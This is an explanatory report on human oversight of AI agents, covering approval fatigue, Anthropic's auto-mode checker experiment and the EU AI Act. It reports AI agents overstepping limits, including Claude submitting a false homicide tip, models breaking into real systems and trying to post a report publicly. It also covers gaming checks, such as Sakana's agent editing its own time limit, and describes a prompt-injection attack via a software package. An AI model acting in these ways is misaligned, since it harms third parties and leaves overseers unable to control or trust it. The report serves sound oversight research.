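Aviation rules went further than trading rules by requiring people to obey the machine. The change came after a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

Both planes were flying at 36,000 feet in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide managed from Zurich. One controller was working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision.

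Each plane also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. Seven seconds after the controller spoke, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew descended as instructed. The Russian crew also descended, following the controller, who repeated his instruction because he couldn't see the ones from TCAS.

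If a second controller had been working, someone would probably have separated the planes minutes earlier. But with only 40 seconds left, one person speaking to two crews by radio couldn't coordinate them as quickly as two computers could. German investigators found that the rules on what pilots should do about TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide in 2007.

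The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, clarified its rules after the accident. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. While a pilot is following a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from others affected by its manoeuvre.

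When TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, orders a manoeuvre, pilots usually still fly it themselves, and the system's design assumes that they will begin within about five seconds. Some Airbus planes can fly the manoeuvre automatically. Giving TCAS this authority is justified because it does one narrow job with good information, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. Few jobs for AI agents meet those conditions. An accountant should be able to stop a payment even if an agent has marked it as urgent. But a company can decide in advance whose instruction prevails when an agent and its overseer disagree, because there may be no time to settle this in an emergency.

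### Patriot missiles and human judgment

Air defence crews have the same shortage of time, but an automatic decision to fire can't be reversed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

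A minute is long enough for the crew to press a button or leave it alone, but it is much less useful if nearly everything they can check comes from the system that made the mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army trained crews to trust its software. The crew could formally meet the time condition without having a real chance to understand what they were looking at.

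The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (last revised in 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding where to place a system, what it may fire at and when to switch it on, so a person need not approve every shot. The directive also exempts certain human-supervised defensive systems from an extra review by senior officials. These systems protect bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come very fast or in large numbers.

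### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work took up to about 880,000 agent-hours, though probably fewer, since OpenAI moved some agents onto the problem partway through.

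Reviewing each agent's work for one minute in every hour would have taken about 14,700 person-hours, or 167 people working without pause for the 88 hours. If reviewers worked eight-hour shifts and spent 70% of their time on reviews, OpenAI would have needed more than 700 people.

Even then, they would have seen very little. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models write, or roughly 150,000 per agent-hour. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 110,000 words an hour from each agent, the length of a novel. A person can read perhaps 250 words in one minute, around 0.2% of an agent's hourly output. Reading everything as it was produced would take some 74,000 people working day and night. The agents also sent each other 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second.

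People did influence the work, but on a much slower timescale. According to OpenAI, staff chose the problems, moved agents between them, used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model. These decisions took place over hours, so people had time to make them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. On these numbers, the Navier–Stokes agents would have saturated human review from the first hour.

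### But aren't most actions harmless?

One argument for not reading every line is that most of what agents do is harmless or easy to undo. This is a good argument for the Navier–Stokes agents, which worked in isolation with a stored copy of the internet, so a bad idea mostly wasted computing time. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But OpenAI had to arrange the isolation, and few other jobs produce a result that a computer can check so completely.

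Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would still help a great deal with agents that do ordinary office work. A busy coding agent takes 155 actions an hour, and at half a minute per action, one overseer couldn't approve them all. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible applied to these agents, one person could approve the irreversible actions of about 68 agents. With 10,000 agents, though, there would be 12,400 irreversible actions an hour, and the company would need almost 150 people on duty at all times.

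At this scale, software also has to identify which actions are irreversible. If it missed one irreversible action in 100, 124 an hour would go ahead without approval. Even a reversible action can be undone only for a limited time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, for example, it can restore a deleted file only if somebody notices the loss within that time.

Knight's trades are a more serious difficulty for this argument because each of the four million was easy to undo on its own, but undoing them all was very expensive. Anyone who buys 100 shares by mistake can usually sell them a moment later for almost the same price. But according to the SEC, in 37 of the stocks Knight traded, its orders made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

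Small losses can also add up without anyone noticing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. The sums were trivial, and a person asked to approve any one discount might well have agreed. The overall loss was visible only in the monthly accounts. A running total with a limit would have revealed the problem sooner than a review of individual sales.

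Checking a random sample is another way to reduce the attention that oversight requires. If a share p of actions is faulty and a person checks n actions, the chance of seeing at least one fault is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one action in 1,000, checking 3,000 actions gives a 95% chance. At half a minute each, that takes 25 hours, or about three working days for one person. For a fault that affects one action in a million, a 95% chance requires 3 million checks, which take 25,000 hours. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common mistakes that do limited damage, but it offers almost no protection against a rare disaster.

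Agents are also harder to stop when they deal with other companies. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can control the whole system only when it governs every agent in it. A shop could halt all its purchasing agents with one command, but by then a supplier's agents might already have accepted the orders and sent out the lorries.

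## How well do people supervise AI agents in practice?

An overseer may have enough time to read every request from an agent and still approve them all unread. Queueing formulas can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but the companies that sell agents can see what their users approve, reject and interrupt. Anthropic published a study of ordinary use in February 2026 and the results of an experiment in August 2026, both mainly about its coding agent, Claude Code.

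### More freedom and more interruptions

In the February study, the share of sessions that ran without any approvals rose with experience from about 20% to over 40%, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to 9%. The 40% figure is for people who had reached 750 sessions. All had signed up after 19 September 2025, so they had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been bolder than other users from the start.

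Anthropic sees the two trends as a change in the kind of oversight, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may also simply oversee less. Each instruction, or turn, leads to about ten actions on average, so someone who approves every action makes about ten decisions per turn. Someone who lets actions run without approval and interrupts 9% of turns makes about one decision every 11 turns, or 110 actions. The Decoder, a technology news site, leaned toward this explanation, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't step in much more often.

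When people interrupt agents, they mostly don't seem to be looking for danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them the person was adding technical context or correcting a mistake, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people already had what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is weak evidence of whether people would catch a dangerous action.

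Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. That figure is probably too high because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw a person where there was none, though some customers may review work later in ways that Anthropic can't see. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. About 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible. If these were as likely as other calls to have nobody involved, about 2,200 irreversible calls had no person involved, though companies may guard such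 calls more closely.

### One dangerous command

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic wanted to replace most of these requests with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this checker with people.

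A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

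| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human approval and the checker together would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the checker alone. People and the checker tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. A company that keeps human approval of every action as a second safeguard may therefore gain less from it than it would expect from the 13.6% figure.

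Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of drop. If a coding agent asked for approval of all 155 actions in a busy hour, its user would reach the fiftieth in about 20 minutes, roughly the time in which vigilance falls in laboratory tests. Part of the drop may instead come from people who click without reading, since they reach their fiftieth request sooner.

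About 83% of testers approved the command even near the start of the session, so fatigue from the session can't explain those approvals. The testers may have already had a habit of approving commands in their ordinary work, trusted the test environment to be harmless, or failed to understand the command.

Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. In practice, the alternative to an automated checker was therefore often no check.

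### Reasons for caution

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells Claude Code and an agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more paid work. It published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans, alongside a claim that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. But the checker would still have been well ahead of the testers if four times as many of them had refused the command.

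The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command deleted everything. A programmer might look harder at a command aimed at the company's order database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obvious. The 13.6% figure is probably a poor estimate of what programmers catch at work, though they seem unlikely to catch nearly everything.

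A planted command may also be easier for the checker to catch than a real mistake, because it is unrelated to the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that staff examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An independent stress test found a higher miss rate for the checker than Anthropic's experiment did.

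Anthropic improved the checker after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples for two weeks. The checker's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, so Anthropic could not tune the checker to recognise them all.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and someone about to change a live system might choose to approve each step because the work is dangerous. Such work would cause more serious accidents in either mode.

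Willison (2026), a programmer who has written a good deal about the security of coding agents, comments on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that an automated checker is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation. His main worry is an attacker who hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a software package might tell the agent to run a second package before testing the code, and the second package might steal the user's data. Willison doesn't see how any checker could recognise that, so he prefers to keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach.

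The benefit also depends on how people use the time they save. Out of 100 dangerous commands, the testers would have let through about 86 and the checker 11, roughly an eighth as many. If people then ran eight times as many agents, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for a whole task.

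Human review seems to work better when there are few questions and the person already has some idea of the answer. Users review a plan before the work begins, when they still have the goal in mind. The plan is in ordinary language, they can compare it with what they wanted, and rejecting it wastes little work. A request to run a command, by contrast, comes while the user is in the middle of something else, often in terse code and after dozens of harmless requests. The user may have no opinion about the right command, and refusing it holds up the job.

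The 39% figure still doesn't measure how well people catch danger, because someone may reject a plan just to get a different colour scheme. Also, the August experiment planted dangerous commands, not dangerous plans.

Approving an agent's plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, but agents change course when they run into obstacles. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated checker blocked the attempt. The plan would not have included that step, because it became relevant only when the upload failed.

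A company can combine the two kinds of review. The programmer in the online shop could approve a plan to remove duplicate orders and keep the earliest copy of each. Permissions would block the agent from every other table, a checker would look for departures from the plan, and the programmer would review only the final deletion. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A programmer who sees two such requests a day is more likely to read them than one who has approved 50 in the past half-hour.

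### Checking agents' work in a fruit fly laboratory

Refusing a dangerous command is a fairly simple test, because the command is wrong whatever the task. Overseers also have to judge whether an agent has done the job properly. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describes scientists making this judgment in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks to learn whether the agents would do the work in a way that other scientists would accept.

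In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed, then average those results across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the correct ones to pass the laboratory's test. When the scientists checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, but a different one could have given a badly wrong answer.

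This kind of audit, done after the agent has finished, can find errors that checking the result would miss, but it is slow. Passi and Singh describe another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, while working together on one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 250 words a minute, an auditor would need almost half an hour to read the messages and might still not know why the agents had changed their approach.

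Watching an agent while it works leaves more time to prevent harm, but the overseer has to know what to look for. Another of the laboratory's tasks was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a simple graph as a first check. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the two lines on the graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, Ryo can see in seconds, without reading any code, that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

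The graph can't reveal every error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others 1. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, yet the code runs without errors and the graph still looks right. Passi and Singh conclude that developers should show overseers a few signs that matter for the task, not a complete log. An expert in the subject has to choose those signs, and the signs will mostly reveal the kinds of error the expert expected.

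Passi and Singh use "steering" to describe the work people do before an agent starts, which includes setting limits on the agent and telling it how to do the task. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much to tell it. Short instructions let the agent choose its own method, but it did slightly worse with them in one small trial. Detailed instructions helped, but they used more computing and required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves. The project's supervisor worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test of the agent. For an ordinary overseer, the main drawback of detailed instructions is the time they take, and they can't guard against mistakes the overseer hasn't thought of.

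An agent may also work around a limit it can change. When Sakana AI tested an agent that runs scientific experiments, the company set a time limit for each experiment. Some ran over, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. A separate system that the agent couldn't edit would have enforced the limit.

Fieldwork like this can't measure how often agents make such errors or how often people catch them. The scientists were unusually likely to notice errors, because they knew the subject and their job was to examine the agents. A programmer running three agents on a deadline has less time to check each agent's work and would probably miss more errors.

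### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Ryo could recognise a wrong graph because he knew how flies walk and how to analyse their movement. In their August 2026 paper on agents and human oversight, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who rely on agents gradually lose this kind of knowledge.

The argument extends Bainbridge's point about lost practice from industrial automation to AI agents. People who rely on agents get less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and finding their own mistakes, so they become worse at judging the agent's work. Beginners may never acquire the skill. Experts can have the same problem outside the areas they know well, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

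Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents could make this worse. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions, and a tired overseer approves a fluent but incomplete explanation that an alert one might question. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour fluent explanations, and the next overseer will find it harder to notice what is missing. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't measure it in a deployed agent.

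The evidence for skill loss is suggestive but indirect. The paper is a position piece that reviews other people's research, and it reports no experiment that followed the overseers of agents over months or years. One study it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but this doesn't show that programmers become worse at reviewing code. The August experiment measured only what happened within a single session, so it didn't test for long-term skill loss either. Skill loss and fatigue need different remedies, because a break may help a tired overseer recover but won't restore forgotten knowledge of how the database works.

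Claude Code's users adapted quickly to its requests for approval, many of them by turning the requests off. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan.

The paper recommends that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that somebody in the organisation still understands it. It also suggests taking breaks, rotating between tasks, and having someone other than the person who benefits from an agent's work approve it. The last suggestion would be a large change for programmers, who usually oversee the agents they use.

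Employers could also measure how well people review. If someone spends steadily less time on each request but keeps approving the same share, they have probably stopped reading. Employers can also plant known errors, as airport security does, and give people who miss them a break or more training. Under that rule, 86% of Anthropic's testers would have needed a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data against their staff. People may also learn to satisfy the measure without reading, for instance by waiting ten seconds before clicking "approve".

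### A false tip to the police

All of these methods depend on someone monitoring the agent. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September.

In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be making up sample text, not trying to deceive anyone.

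According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told Claude not to buy anything, sign in to websites, open accounts, give out personal data or send anything that could do damage. But the instructions didn't forbid submitting a form. A list of forbidden actions leaves the agent free to do anything the list's author forgot to include. If the instructions had listed what Claude was allowed to do, and software had enforced the list, someone would have had to permit Claude to submit a form to a stranger's website.

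The police website marked Claude's false homicide tip as spam, for reasons officials didn't explain, so it never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes a police statement calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident and another nine to notify the police.

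The tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person, but only after someone at the police department read it and acted on it. An overseer who saw the form the next morning would probably have had time to phone the police and withdraw it, so speed was not the main problem. But it took 72 days for anyone to notice the tip, and even a slow investigation could have gone badly wrong in that time.

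Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incident alongside other cases, some on US government websites, and says that those found so far had minimal real-world impact. In another test, Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic had discovered other incidents late too. When it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, it found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest incident dating from April.

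Anthropic built the model and ran the test that produced the false tip. Its customers may have worse records and fewer people who can read them, but they don't need to read everything. A company could keep a separate list of every form, email and payment its agents send to outsiders, and have someone check it daily. If the agents seldom contact outsiders, the list would be short enough for a made-up murder tip to stand out.

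Anthropic stopped the automated process that had sent the tip and added another check for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so a model in one of them can no longer submit a form to a real website, even if no one is supervising it.

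## What does the law require of those who oversee AI agents?

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require developers of AI systems that it classes as "high-risk" to build them so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Companies that use these systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them. Coding agents generally fall outside the high-risk class, so neither duty applies to them.

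### Which agents count as high-risk?

An agent is high-risk if its developer intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It includes screening job applications but not repairing an online shop's database, even if the agent doing the repair can delete every order. The Act exempts systems in these areas that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow clerical task.

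A second route covers products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices, and the AI safety components inside them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, software meant only for convenience, automation or efficiency doesn't perform a safety function. It still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Driverless cars and drones have their own EU laws, so most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly, but lawmakers plan to add similar requirements to those laws.

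General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same agent can fix code and rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat such an agent as high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if these materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

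If the developer has properly excluded recruitment from the agent's permitted uses and an employer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the law treats the employer as the developer. The employer must then make the system fit for human oversight, and the original developer doesn't have to help. Doing this could be very hard for an employer that has never seen how the agent works inside.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act also excludes personal use. Someone who uses an agent to sort private email has no duties as a deployer, the Act's word for an operating organisation, but a freelance programmer who uses one for paid work does. Systems used only for military purposes are excluded too. The Act gives "operator" another meaning: every business in the supply chain from developer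 to distributor, but not the employee who monitors the agent.

### Article 14: what the developer must build

Suppose a large employer buys an agent that reads 2,000 job applications a day, ranks them and emails the rejections. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 14* requires the developer to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the agent or specify measures for the employer to carry out.

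The overseer must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, interpret its rankings correctly and notice when it behaves strangely, for example by rejecting everyone who has taken parental leave. The developer must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may do little to prevent it. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Even the experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

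The overseer must also be able to ignore, override or reverse what the agent produces. Nobody can unsend a rejection email, but the employer can put the applicant back on the list if the job is still open. Finally, the overseer needs a stop button, or something similar, that halts the agent in a safe state. If the overseer stops the agent after 900 rejections, those 900 people have already had their emails. A better design might hold all the emails until the evening, so that an overseer who stops the agent at noon does so before any are sent.

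These requirements are flexible. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and they apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A developer could argue that approving each day's list is enough, while a regulator might also want alerts.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14's one rule about staffing applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to someone on its list of banned fans, security staff can't turn the visitor away when only one person has confirmed the match.

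If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one in 100. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the second check probably catches fewer errors than that.

The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match could do the most damage in these areas, because it might lead to an arrest or a deportation.

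### Article 26: what the operating organisation must do

The employer's main duty is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Overseers who are promised authority may not have it in practice. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

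The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the employer to follow the developer's instructions and monitor the agent. If the employer has reason to think the agent poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must tell applicants and affected workers about the agent, and keep the agent's logs for at least six months. That is longer than the 72 days Anthropic took to discover its model's false murder tip, but the Act doesn't set how often anyone must read the logs.

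Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties are weak. They read the law as requiring the developer to specify oversight measures, but not clearly requiring the employer to carry them out. This may be too pessimistic, because Article 13 requires the developer to describe the measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26 requires the employer to follow those instructions. If the instructions require someone to approve each batch of rejections, an employer that skips this step will find it hard to claim that it followed them.

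Under the Act, a breach of Article 14 or 26 can lead to a fine for the company, but not for the employee who was overseeing the system. The fine can be up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Article 4: AI literacy

The Article 4 duty covers every AI system used at work, including coding agents, so it is the only one of these duties that applies to most of the overseers described so far. It originally required companies to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since July 2026, companies only have to take measures to help staff develop it, and they don't have to guarantee any particular level for anyone.

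The European Union said it made the change because strict obligations didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. A bakery that uses a chatbot to answer email is a good example. But the softer wording also applies to a company that runs 1,000 AI agents, which could probably comply by offering its overseers a short course that none of them has to pass.

### When the duties start

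The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 113* as amended, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Articles 14 and 26 are therefore not yet binding at the end of 2026, but Article 4 has applied since February 2025.

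A developer that lawfully put a model of agent on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Developers update their agents often, so how long this exemption lasts depends largely on which updates the authorities regard as significant.

Job applicants already have some protection under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 generally bars fully automated decisions that have serious effects. When it allows one on the basis of a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene. The EDPS warns that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect left the decision to the machine.

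### The draft standard on oversight

The Act largely leaves it to technical standards to define what words like "effectively" mean in practice. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft standard on human oversight, has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias". It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and later review. It also has clauses on the competence and independence of people who review face matches.

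Judging by the draft's headings, developers would at least have to consider how quickly an overseer can react and what happens when the overseer has too much to do. But BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It would affect an employer that runs the agent mostly through the developer's manual.

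DIN published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), have set up a fast track for delayed AI standards that skips the final vote if the first consultation goes well. Comments are then addressed only in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, its clause on overload may be published unchanged even if commenters think it is too weak. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

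### What the Act leaves out

This table compares Articles 4, 14 and 26 with rules for other machines.

| | Example from another field | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | US drone pilots must pass an exam | None. The employer judges competence |
| Supervision ratio | One drone per pilot in the US, without a waiver | None |
| Limit on hours | 9 to 14 hours on duty for US airline pilots | None |
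| Time to respond | British trading systems must alert staff within five seconds | None for stopping the system. Reports are due "immediately" or "without undue delay" |

An employer could assign one trained manager to watch the agent that handles 2,000 applications a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 seconds for each application. Article 26 protects the employer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures. A regulator could reply that the manager lacks the "necessary support", but the Act doesn't say how much is necessary.

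General employment law fills part of the gap on hours. EU working-time rules limit most employees to an average of 48 hours a week and give them 11 hours of rest a day. But they require a break only when the working day is longer than six hours, which is far too late to prevent a vigilance decrement.

The developer could fill some of the other gaps by stating in its instructions, for example, that one person may oversee at most five agents or must answer an alert within a minute. But like the drone manufacturers under the proposed US rules, it would have a commercial reason to set generous limits. For most high-risk systems the developer also assesses its own compliance, so the agent could go on sale without anyone outside the company checking those limits.

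### Does real-time oversight suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 is poorly suited to agents. It assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing in real time, and that someone can halt the system or reverse its actions. Agents may be too fast and too numerous for a person to follow. An automatic kill switch works only if its designers can predict what should trigger it, which is difficult when agents meet new situations. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state, and some actions can't be undone.

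They add that developers often build agents on another company's AI model, and that the Act doesn't require that company to tell them enough to explain the agent's behaviour to an overseer. The EU's voluntary code of practice for makers of the most capable models lists loss of control as a risk but doesn't discuss emergency stops. Close supervision is also expensive, and a company that buys an agent to replace human work may see little point in paying someone to watch everything it does.

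The EDPS defends real-time oversight because it happens while a person can still prevent harm. It also argues that human judgment is needed when automated systems encounter conditions their designers didn't foresee. But it warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The EDPS's argument depends on a person reviewing decisions before they take effect. An overseer can do that without watching the agent constantly, for example by approving the day's rejections in the evening. The argument about kill switches is also weaker against a manual stop button, because a person can stop an agent without having predicted the problem, as Knight Capital's staff could have done with their trading system.

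Gardhouse and colleagues are right about actions that take effect at once, such as deleting a file. Article 14 might still allow for such actions, since it requires oversight measures to match the system's autonomy, and the draft standard has a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Regulators could accept advance approval, or a firm limit on what the agent can delete, in place of a person watching. They could also accept a stop button that is useless against such actions, which the Act's wording doesn't clearly rule out.

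### Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and data before using it, to decide who is accountable, and to require a person's approval at checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises them to train overseers and check that the oversight still works, which the EU's rules on literacy don't require. But the framework is voluntary, so an overworked overseer can't rely on it to refuse more agents.

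In a separate report from a May 2026 conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs, being able to trace its identity, being able to interrupt it, and having humans oversee it. According to the report, some of the methods are much less mature than others, especially those for groups of agents.

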